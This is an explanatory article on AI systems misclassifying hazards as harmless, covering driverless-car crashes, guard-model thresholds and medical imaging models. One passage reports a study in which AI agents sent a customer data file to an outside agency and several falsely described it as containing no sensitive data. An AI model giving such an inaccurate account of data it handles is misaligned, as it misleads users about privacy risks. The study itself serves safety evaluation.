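# When AI Systems Classify Hazards as Harmless

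## What it means to classify a hazard as harmless

An AI system classifies a hazard as harmless when it detects something dangerous but puts it in a category that calls for no special care. A hazard here is any object, message, state or action that can cause serious harm if the system treats it as ordinary. The error occurs wherever software sorts its inputs before acting on them, including in driverless cars, programs that read medical scans, filters that screen messages, and agents, which are language models that work in steps by calling software tools and reading the results.

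In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot comes round a corner, and its camera picks up a worker crouching beside a stack of cartons. The robot's software draws a box around the worker in the image, compares the contents with its list of categories, and assigns the label "carton" with a probability of 95%. Because the software treats cartons as stationary, the robot keeps its speed and plans a path that passes 20 centimetres from the worker's back.

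### Three ways to fail

The same near miss could have happened in other ways. The software might have drawn no box around the worker because the worker's grey coat blended into the wall, and the robot would have planned its path as if that stretch of floor were empty. Or the software might have correctly labelled the worker "person", but the robot would not have slowed down because someone had switched off the routine that slows it near people.

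An undetected hazard, a misclassified hazard and an ignored hazard look the same to the worker. All three are misses, or false negatives, in which the system fails to treat a hazard as a hazard. But they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. A better camera might help the system detect a worker in a grey coat, but it does little for a worker the system already detects and misclassifies. The discussion below covers misclassified hazards.

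Researchers who work on object detectors, the programs that find and name things in images, already distinguish missed objects from misclassified ones. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for sorting detectors' mistakes, counts a classification error when the detector locates an object correctly but gives it the wrong class, and counts an object as missed when no detection accounts for it. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes a method for estimating how likely each of a detector's boxes is to be wrong. The method has to leave out missed objects because they have no boxes to assign probabilities to. A misclassified hazard has a box, a label and a score, which a second model or a person can still check.

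*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) made similar distinctions for agents. The study cut off records of tool-using tasks at a risky point, had 20 language models write the next thought and action, and graded the two separately. At D0, the lowest grade for the thought, the model treats the request as routine. At D1 it mentions the risky element as a plain fact, at D2 it judges that element a reason for concern, and at D3 it spells out what could go wrong. D1 comes close to a pure misclassified hazard, because the model mentions the dangerous element without recognizing the danger. Mentioning it helped very little. In scenarios where there was no safe way to do the task, 75–95% of the actions that followed a D1 thought were unsafe, which for several models was as bad as D0 or worse. Among the leading models, the rate fell by 33 to 67 percentage points once the thought reached D2.

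In one scenario, models changed how they classified a file even though its contents stayed the same. A user wanted an agent to send an outside marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. When the user asked for a check for sensitive data first, eight of nine models held the file back or looked further. In another version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then became unavailable, and all nine models sent the file. Seven that had previously recognised the risk now used the user's label and described the file as standard marketing contact information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised privacy law but sent the file anyway, so it ignored the hazard rather than misclassifying it. The user's approval arguably made the transfer legitimate, but several models also described the file as free of sensitive data, which was still false.

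Shang and colleagues examined 447 unsafe outcomes in scenarios that either increased the number of people affected or removed human oversight. In 77% of them, the model's thought was graded D0 or D1, and in 22% the model had named the risk and gone ahead. The 77% is best read as an upper limit on the share of misclassified hazards, because it also includes cases where the model never mentioned the dangerous element. The grades are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with each other on the thought grade only about 64% of the time.

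Lack of knowledge explains little of why AI systems classify hazards as harmless. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 risky cases. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given an abstract description, but only 60–88% of the time when given the full record of the same case. When they had to act in the case themselves, only 5–26% of their actions were completely safe. Those models are old now, but the decline across the three results shows that a system can know a kind of thing is dangerous and still fail to recognise an instance of it.

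Real accidents often mix the failures. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her but labelled her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but, as The Standard reported, it then suppressed hard braking.

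### From input to label

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. In most modern ones, a neural network first turns the input, say the pixels inside the robot's box, into one number per category. These numbers are scores (the technical word is logits). A higher score means a better fit, but the scores have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

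$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of category $k$, $K$ is the number of categories, and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The classifier picks the category with the highest probability as its label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call that highest probability the classifier's confidence. More loosely, confidence is any probability a system assigns to its own label.

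Suppose the robot has three categories and the network gives the crouching worker a score of 4.5 for "carton", 1.0 for "person" and 0.5 for "forklift". Softmax turns these into 95%, 3% and 2%.

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the list, whatever is in front of the camera, so the robot would have to label even a ladder or a dog as a carton, a person or a forklift. A fixed list of categories from which the system must choose one for every input is called a closed label set. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as the normal condition of traditional classifiers. Softmax also responds only to the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three of the robot's scores would still give 95% carton. The figure therefore shows only that "carton" scored higher than "person" and "forklift", and doesn't measure how much the object looks like a carton.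 *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) addresses a difficult version of this problem, in which inputs belong to no category on the list but are close enough to one that the classifier accepts them with high confidence.

Whether the robot's 95% confidence is believable depends on its calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In the standard illustration, from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If only 80 of every 100 labels the robot gives with 95% confidence are right, the robot is overconfident, and training can make a network overconfident. Calibration describes a batch of predictions, so it can't show whether a particular label is right. Even a perfectly calibrated robot gets one in twenty of its 95% labels wrong, and the wrong labels could be the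 ones it gives to people.

The robot's designers could make it slow down whenever the probability of "person" exceeds 2%, regardless of the winning label. It would then have slowed for the crouching worker, because the probability of "person" was 3%, even though the label was "carton". The 2% is a threshold, the hazard probability above which the system acts as if the hazard were real. A lower threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms (false positives), which are harmless cases that the system treats as hazards. The right setting therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is.

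### When a language model does the labelling

A guard model labels the messages sent to or from another model as safe or harmful. Many guard models are themselves language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that could come next. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a system in which the first token of the guard's answer is either "safe" or "unsafe". The software uses softmax to convert the scores for those two tokens into probabilities, then compares the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold. If "safe" scores 2.0 and "unsafe" scores 1.4, the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.35. The system would block that message at a threshold of 0.3 but let it through as safe at 0.5.

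Some systems add a middle option between refusing a prompt and allowing it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for language models in Bangla that uses a much simpler classifier, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 43%. It sends the prompt for review when even the most probable label gets 55% or less, and otherwise lets it pass. Review catches prompts the classifier is unsure about, but a dangerous prompt with a 95% probability of "safe" passes both tests, so confidently misclassified hazards are much harder to deal with than doubtful ones.

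An agent usually classifies a hazard by writing a sentence in its reasoning, such as "this is a test database", rather than by choosing from a list of labels. The sentence functions as a label because the actions the agent generates next depend on it. Since the agent could have written anything, a closed set of labels cannot fully explain these errors.

A language model's confidence is also harder to interpret. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for measuring it into three families, based on token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked. These methods can give different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. A report that "the model was 95% sure"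 is therefore incomplete without the method used to get that figure. An agent may also have no numerical threshold, only a point at which it stops and asks.

### Why accuracy hides the error

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all cases that are hazards, is 0.1%. The filter catches 80 of the dangerous messages and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 500 messages. That makes about 520 errors, for an accuracy of about 99.5%. A filter that called every message safe would make only 100 errors, for an accuracy of 99.9%, but it would miss every dangerous message.

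| | Working filter | Filter that calls everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught | 80 | 0 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy | about 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 0% |

The useless filter has the higher accuracy. Missing all 100 dangerous messages lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while the working filter's false alarms lower its accuracy by 0.5. Google warns of the same problem in its machine learning course. Kauchak (2025) gives a more extreme example in *Imbalanced Data*, a university lecture, where 0.003% of emails are phishing attempts and a classifier reaches 99.997% accuracy. Labelling every email "not phishing" would do exactly as well. Base rates this low are not unusual. OpenAI describes the ChatGPT conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania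 or suicidal thinking as extremely rare.

Measuring calibration does not show that the filter is useless either. The filter is right 99.9% of the time, so if it gives each "safe" label a confidence of 99.9%, it is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant confidence equal to the overall rate of correct answers is always calibrated, but gives no hint of which answers are more likely to be wrong.

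So overall accuracy cannot measure how often a system passes hazards as harmless. Whoever tests the system has to report the miss rate on hazards separately:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{hazards missed}}{\text{all hazards}}$$

The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the system flags, should be reported with the miss rate, because a filter that flags everything misses nothing. With only 100 dangerous messages in the test, a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. In a message filter, which reads everything, each miss is a misclassified hazard, whereas the miss rate of a robot or a car also includes the people its software never detected. An average over all hazards can also hide a failure to catch one kind of hazard. For example, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a guard model that computes a new probability of harm at every token of a reply.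 Decision rules that wait for a long run of high probabilities cannot catch a very short harmful reply. These misses do not show in F1, a common summary score that combines the share of hazards caught with the share of flags that are correct, because most test sets contain few such replies.

The 20 messages that the working filter let through raise two questions. Why does the wrong label so often come with high confidence, when low confidence would at least prompt a second look? And what reduces such errors?

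## Road hazards read as harmless objects

A driverless car has to predict where everything around it will be in a few seconds, and each prediction depends partly on the label it gives the object. If the software classifies a moving object as stationary, it plans a path as though the object will stay where it is. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe is an unusually detailed example, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's labels and predicted paths almost moment by moment. The software is no longer in use, since Uber changed it within months.

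### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The road was dry and had street lighting. A 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle had started to cross from the median, at a point with no crosswalk. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

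The vehicle's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
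| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The board attributed this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber had not designed the system to allow for.

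### How the label set the path

For most labels, the software assumed that the object had a goal. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, to continue along that lane. It assumed no goal for unknown objects, which it labeled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already found it. Put very simply, history lets a system predict how far across the road someone will be:

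$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + v\,\tau, \qquad v = \frac{x(t) - x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

$x(t)$ is the person's distance across the road now, $x(t-\Delta)$ is that distance a moment earlier, $v$ is the person's sideways speed, and $\tau$ is how far ahead in time the system predicts. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane on Mill Avenue. But the calculation needs the earlier position, and Uber's software discarded it every time the label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software predicted a relabelled object's path from its new label alone.

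At 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, the software therefore treated the woman as a new object that was standing still. It also mispredicted her path when the label stayed the same. When "vehicle" held steady at 3.9 seconds, and "bicycle" at 2.5, the software again had some history to work with, but it predicted that she would travel up the left-hand lane, parallel to the car, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The software finally detected the danger at 1.2 seconds because she was by then in the car's lane; the label was "bicycle", as it had been at 2.5.

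The delay left the car too little distance to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact, and steady braking at roughly 3 m/s², less than half of what Uber allowed the software, would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop, even at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s².

### Why the car did not brake

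When the software detected the emergency, it started a routine called action suppression. The routine held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the routine because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

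The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car still did not brake hard. Uber's rules allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether, and by then braking could not prevent it. Instead, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Based on the board's figures, the suppressed second probably contributed less to her death than the earlier labels did. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. Under that cap, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph. These rough calculations ignore any delay in the brakes. A correct label a few seconds earlier could have prevented the collision.

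The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, rather than the label, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

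The board traced the operator's distraction to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division. The company assessed risks poorly and rarely checked what its operators were doing, although it had the means to. It also lacked adequate safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had recently cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

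The two explanations are compatible. The board expected a system under development to make mistakes, and faulted Uber for failing to manage the risk that its software would misclassify a person and mispredict their path. Uber had instead removed several safeguards that could have caught the error.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changes. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a crash as well as to prevent one, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed many things at once,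 it is unclear from the result how much keeping earlier positions helped. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Objects outside the label set

Uber's software could label an object "other" instead of forcing it into a familiar category, and it did so for part of the approach. That should have been safer than "vehicle", because it correctly marked the object as unidentified. But an unknown category protects people only if the system treats the objects in it with caution, and Uber had programmed its software to assume that they do not move.

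A system first has to detect that an object is unfamiliar. The simplest method is to reject the label when the highest softmax probability is low. This works for ambiguous cases, but because of how it was trained, a network can also assign a high probability to a label for an object unlike any in its training data. Another method is to train a network to score how unfamiliar each part of the image is, for example by pasting animals or furniture into ordinary road scenes and teaching the network to mark them.

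A third method is to avoid obstacles without classifying them. Lidar can show that something solid is on the road, and repeated scans can show whether it is moving. The car can then steer clear of it, whether it is a person with a bicycle, a loose wheel or a cow. The sensors in Tempe supplied much of the data this method needs, since they tracked the woman until the crash, but the software did not carry her movement over when it changed her label. But steam, spray and drifting plastic bags can also look solid to a sensor, so a car that avoids everything will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

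Researchers often judge these methods by their false alarm rate when set to find 95% of the unfamiliar pixels in a picture. A low rate can be misleading. If a lost tyre covers 500 pixels of a one-million-pixel picture, a method that finds 95% of the tyre with a 1% false alarm rate marks 475 pixels of tyre and about 10,000 pixels of harmless road, sky and buildings. The software then has to work out which of the marked patches to brake for.

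Another approach uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. In principle they can describe an object that no engineer put on a list, but that does not guarantee they will pick out the right danger.

### Vision-language models on Bangladeshi roads

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. Most driving datasets are built around Western roads and seldom show the ways rickshaws, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians share the road there. For each photograph, a model had to decide whether there was a major hazard, choose the main one from a list, judge when it would become dangerous and how severe it was, and recommend what a careful driver should do. Because the list included categories such as informal pedestrian crossings, waterlogging and views blocked by a bus or truck,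 the study tested unfamiliar scenes more than objects without a category.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correct | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| Severity correct | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% |
| Share of the 58 high-severity cases rated high | 5.2% | 0% | 22.4% |

The models scored between 88.0% and 89.2% when asked whether a picture contained a hazard. But 89% of the pictures did, so a model that always answered yes would have done about as well.

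Qwen labeled rickshaws and easybikes (battery-powered rickshaws) as the main hazard in 426 of the 500 pictures (85.2%), but they were the main hazard in only 205. A program that always gave this answer would have been right 41% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

The severity ratings are more worrying. InternVL had the best overall score but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases, because it rated most scenes as medium. In one picture, a pedestrian was in immediate and serious danger, but the models focused on a rickshaw and rated the scene medium. MiniCPM caught 13 of the 58, partly because it used the high rating too freely. It was much worse at judging timing. It got the timing right in only eight pictures and never described a danger as one that might develop later, which was the right answer for 404.

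The models were less bad at recommending actions than at identifying hazards. In 67% to 73% of pictures, at least one action a model recommended was on the annotators' list, since the models often suggested slowing down and preparing to brake. They had more trouble with advice that depended on the scene, such as watching for what a parked bus might be hiding. Their full set of actions matched the annotators' in fewer than 2% of pictures.

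All three are small open models, and two ran at reduced numerical precision to fit into memory, so the scores are weak evidence of how the largest commercial models would perform. Al Maruf and colleagues also chose the pictures for variety and difficulty, so the scores do not estimate performance on ordinary Bangladeshi roads. One student labelled each picture before a review, and the researchers did not measure how often independent labellers would agree. The lack of an agreement measure matters especially for severity, because a single photograph does not show how fast anything is moving.

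Tests suggest that models other than these three also have poor vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 models on 522 visual tasks by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible in the picture, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture did not show directly, such as a person's intention or a hidden object, and only 5% came from faulty logic. These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they do not show how often the models failed.

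*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests the same weakness with 2,876 short questions about pictures, all of which ordinary people can answer reliably. The questions range from reading text to tracking objects, and models showed consistent weaknesses. Neither test is about driving, but a driver constantly has to judge which way someone is facing and what may be behind a parked van. Better reasoning can't make up for misreading the scene.

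### A flooded road in San Antonio

The models in the Bangladesh test often recommended slowing down even when they had misjudged the danger, but slowing down was not enough to protect a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. The empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In its recall filing, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood then carried the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). No one was hurt.

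In Tempe, the software mislabeled the hazard from the start. In San Antonio, the label was close to correct but the vehicle drove in anyway, so at least part of the fault lay in how the software acted on the label. In that respect, the San Antonio case is closer to ignoring a hazard than to misclassifying one.

The word "potentially" leaves it unclear whether the software underestimated the water or responded too weakly to it, and Waymo left the filing's space for the cause blank. A flooded lane may hold a few centimetres of water or enough to float a car, and the depth is hard to judge from the surface. Software that cannot determine the depth might slow down as a compromise, which is sensible for a puddle but useless in a deep flood. The Next Web reported that Waymo's decision system had no condition that would force a stop for water in the car's path.

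The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These restrictions reduce how often cars encounter floods, but do not help a car that encounters one unexpectedly. They did not prevent a later incident in Atlanta, where, The Next Web reported, a storm caused flooding before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert.

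Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in the spring, and it was still pausing service over flood risk that November. It suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused service again ahead of forecast storms and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo may have had a software fix by then, but the pauses suggest that it did not want to rely on one in severe weather.

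Making the cars stop for water can also obstruct traffic. On 18 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes and made a traffic jam worse. Stopping may have been right for the car, but the drivers behind it needed it to recognise that the lane was passable.

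### Closed lanes and crash rates

An earlier Waymo recall concerned a similar problem with freeway construction zones, and the company tried to fix both how its software classified the zones and how the car responded to them. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes software that recognises the zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June 2026.

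The repair did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were forming a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Public accounts do not show whether the software mistook the police vehicles for slow traffic or recognised the roadblock and tried to pass it anyway. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. A second recall of the same fleet addressed the cars' failure to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already fixed that problem with new software, but its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

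These incidents show how driverless cars fail, but not how often. Even Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. Rivers cites Waymo's own estimate that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Any such comparison depends on matching the human drivers to the same kinds of roads and conditions. But even if the true advantage were considerably smaller, a few widely reported failures would not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

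A low crash rate does not mean that the cars rarely misjudge hazards. A car could crash much less often than people do and still drive into roadworks that almost any human driver would avoid. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, so a count of serious crashes would omit all of them. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many closed lanes the cars came to and handled correctly.

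## Disease read as normal in medical images and questions

In medicine, the harmless category is usually "normal" or "benign". Doctors can often check the label later, because a biopsy or a new symptom shows whether the patient was ill. These checks point to two common reasons why software gives that label to sick patients. First, a dangerous form of a disease can be so rare within a broad category that missing it barely changes the average score. Second, a model can base its answer on the wording of the question and what is usually true, and make little use of the image.

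### Rare forms inside a broad label

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can kill a patient if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, and a patient who already has one is in much less danger. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and 0.77 for patients without one.

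Chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, so the network could do well by recognising the drain. It did worst on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because they had not yet been treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers several unrecorded subgroups and the model performs better on some than on others.

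The average hides the problem because each subgroup counts only in proportion to its size:

$$\text{overall miss rate} = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the subgroups' shares of all cases, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their miss rates. Suppose a network misses 5% of patients with drains, who make up 80% of cases, and 40% of patients without drains. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. A hospital that saw only the overall rate would not know that the network misses 40% of untreated patients.

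The same thing happened with a very accurate hip fracture detector, which missed only about 12 of 643 fractures. Cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, made up 13% of the cases but accounted for about seven of the misses. Besides rarity, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues blame subtle signs, unreliable training labels and misleading clues such as the drain.

The researchers tried three ways of finding hidden subgroups. A specialist can list and label the subtypes in the test set beforehand, but may leave out one that matters. A radiologist can look through the network's mistakes for patterns, which is how they noticed the drains. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, only 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. Clustering was much less informative on X-rays of bones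 and joints.

Splitting patients by recorded attributes cannot expose a subgroup that nobody recorded, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. Clustering can also fail, because training teaches networks to discard details that seem irrelevant to the label, and those details may be what distinguishes the subgroup. Some training methods improve results for the worst-served group, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume developers know, at least roughly, which patients belong to it.

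### Cancers that screening software scored as low risk

In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) looked for a subgroup problem in software already in clinical use. They followed up 24,427 screening mammograms from one US institution, where the program Transpara rated each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Radiologists could see the rating but made the decision themselves.

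The software gave a low rating to about 10% of cancers in women who had had breast surgery and about 10% in women with a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast, compared with about 8% in other women. The small difference is reassuring because the software seemed likely to do worse in these two groups, but they contained only 21 and 20 cancers, so the true miss rate in either could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. False alarms differed more clearly. Among women without cancer, the software gave an elevated rating to about 6% of those with past surgery or a clip, compared with 2.7% of the others.

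Across all three groups, 17 of the 205 cancers were in mammograms that the software had rated low. Radiologists caught nine of these at screening. They missed the other eight, along with ten cancers in mammograms that the software had rated intermediate or elevated. All 18 missed cancers were found within a year. In the ten with higher ratings, the software had marked the actual cancer in only three and a different part of the breast in seven, so a count based only on the overall rating would treat those seven as successes.

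Some of these cancers may not have been misclassified hazards. Nine of the 18 were found on MRI scans, which can show tumours that a mammogram does not, so the software may have had nothing to detect in some cases. The study also had no comparison group in which radiologists read without the software, so it cannot show whether a low rating made them less careful.

Software can help doctors miss fewer cancers even if it labels some cancers as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, includes 260,739 examinations that radiologists read with AI support. The radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. That count is a minimum because it excludes any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. The software's "safety net", an alert for suspicious examinations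 that a radiologist had judged normal, led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

### Answers that ignore the image

A vision-language model can answer questions about an X-ray, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung). If the answer in its training data was usually "yes", the model can often be right without using the X-ray. To test for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, asked each question again in five other wordings and also asked it without the image. They used the results to sort every answer into one of four groups.

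| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

They tested five versions of two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, on two sets of yes-or-no questions. The first had 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, with about as many "yes" answers as "no". The second had 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 81% of the correct answers were "yes".

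A model can answer consistently without using the patient's X-ray, though developers often treat consistency as a sign of reliability. Rewording tests change only the question, so they can show that a model is unstable, but a program that always printed "yes" would pass every one. When the PadChest questions were reworded, the published version of LLaVA-Rad changed its answer to only 1.5% of them, but 98.5% of its answers were in the dangerous group.

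Training a model to be consistent can make this worse. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, extra training cut the share of MedGemma's answers that changed with the wording from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the dangerous share rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. Part of that rise occurred because only consistent answers can count as dangerous. But among the consistent answers, the share that stayed the same without the image also rose, from 45% to 82%. The effect depends on the model, since LLaVA-Rad's dangerous share on PadChest fell to 44.7% after similar training.

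The dangerous answers were often right. For one version of MedGemma, 99.6% of them were correct on PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the 81% of questions whose answer was "yes", which reward a model for saying "yes" regardless of the image. This can explain only part of the result, because always saying "yes" would score only 81% on the full set. Their breakdown shows that the right answer was "no" for roughly a quarter of this dangerous group, and the model got nearly all of those right too. It must have been able to infer the answers from the questions alone. In one example, it correctly answered "no" when asked about any acute abnormality, with or without the X-ray.

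Because each question had only two possible answers, the published figures also imply that this version would have scored about 98% without images, compared with 72% with them. A high score on such a set is almost no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Confidence did not reveal the problem either, since it was higher on average for the dangerous answers than for the fragile ones.

The test has a weakness, because a model may interpret an X-ray correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, replacing the X-ray with another patient's for which the right answer was the opposite. A model that had relied on the image should then change its answer. Four of the eight open systems tested clearly used the image, but they changed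 only 48% to 60% of their correct answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

A model that tends to answer "no" when asked whether a finding is present will read some disease as normal, while one that always answers "yes" will raise many false alarms but never miss disease. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-4 answered "yes" to only 8.4% of such questions, though the correct answer was "yes" for about 60%. Three other models usually based their answers on the image, but when the researchers replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer these models gave to such questions was "no". If an image upload failed in a clinic, a "no" like this could be mistaken for a normal result.

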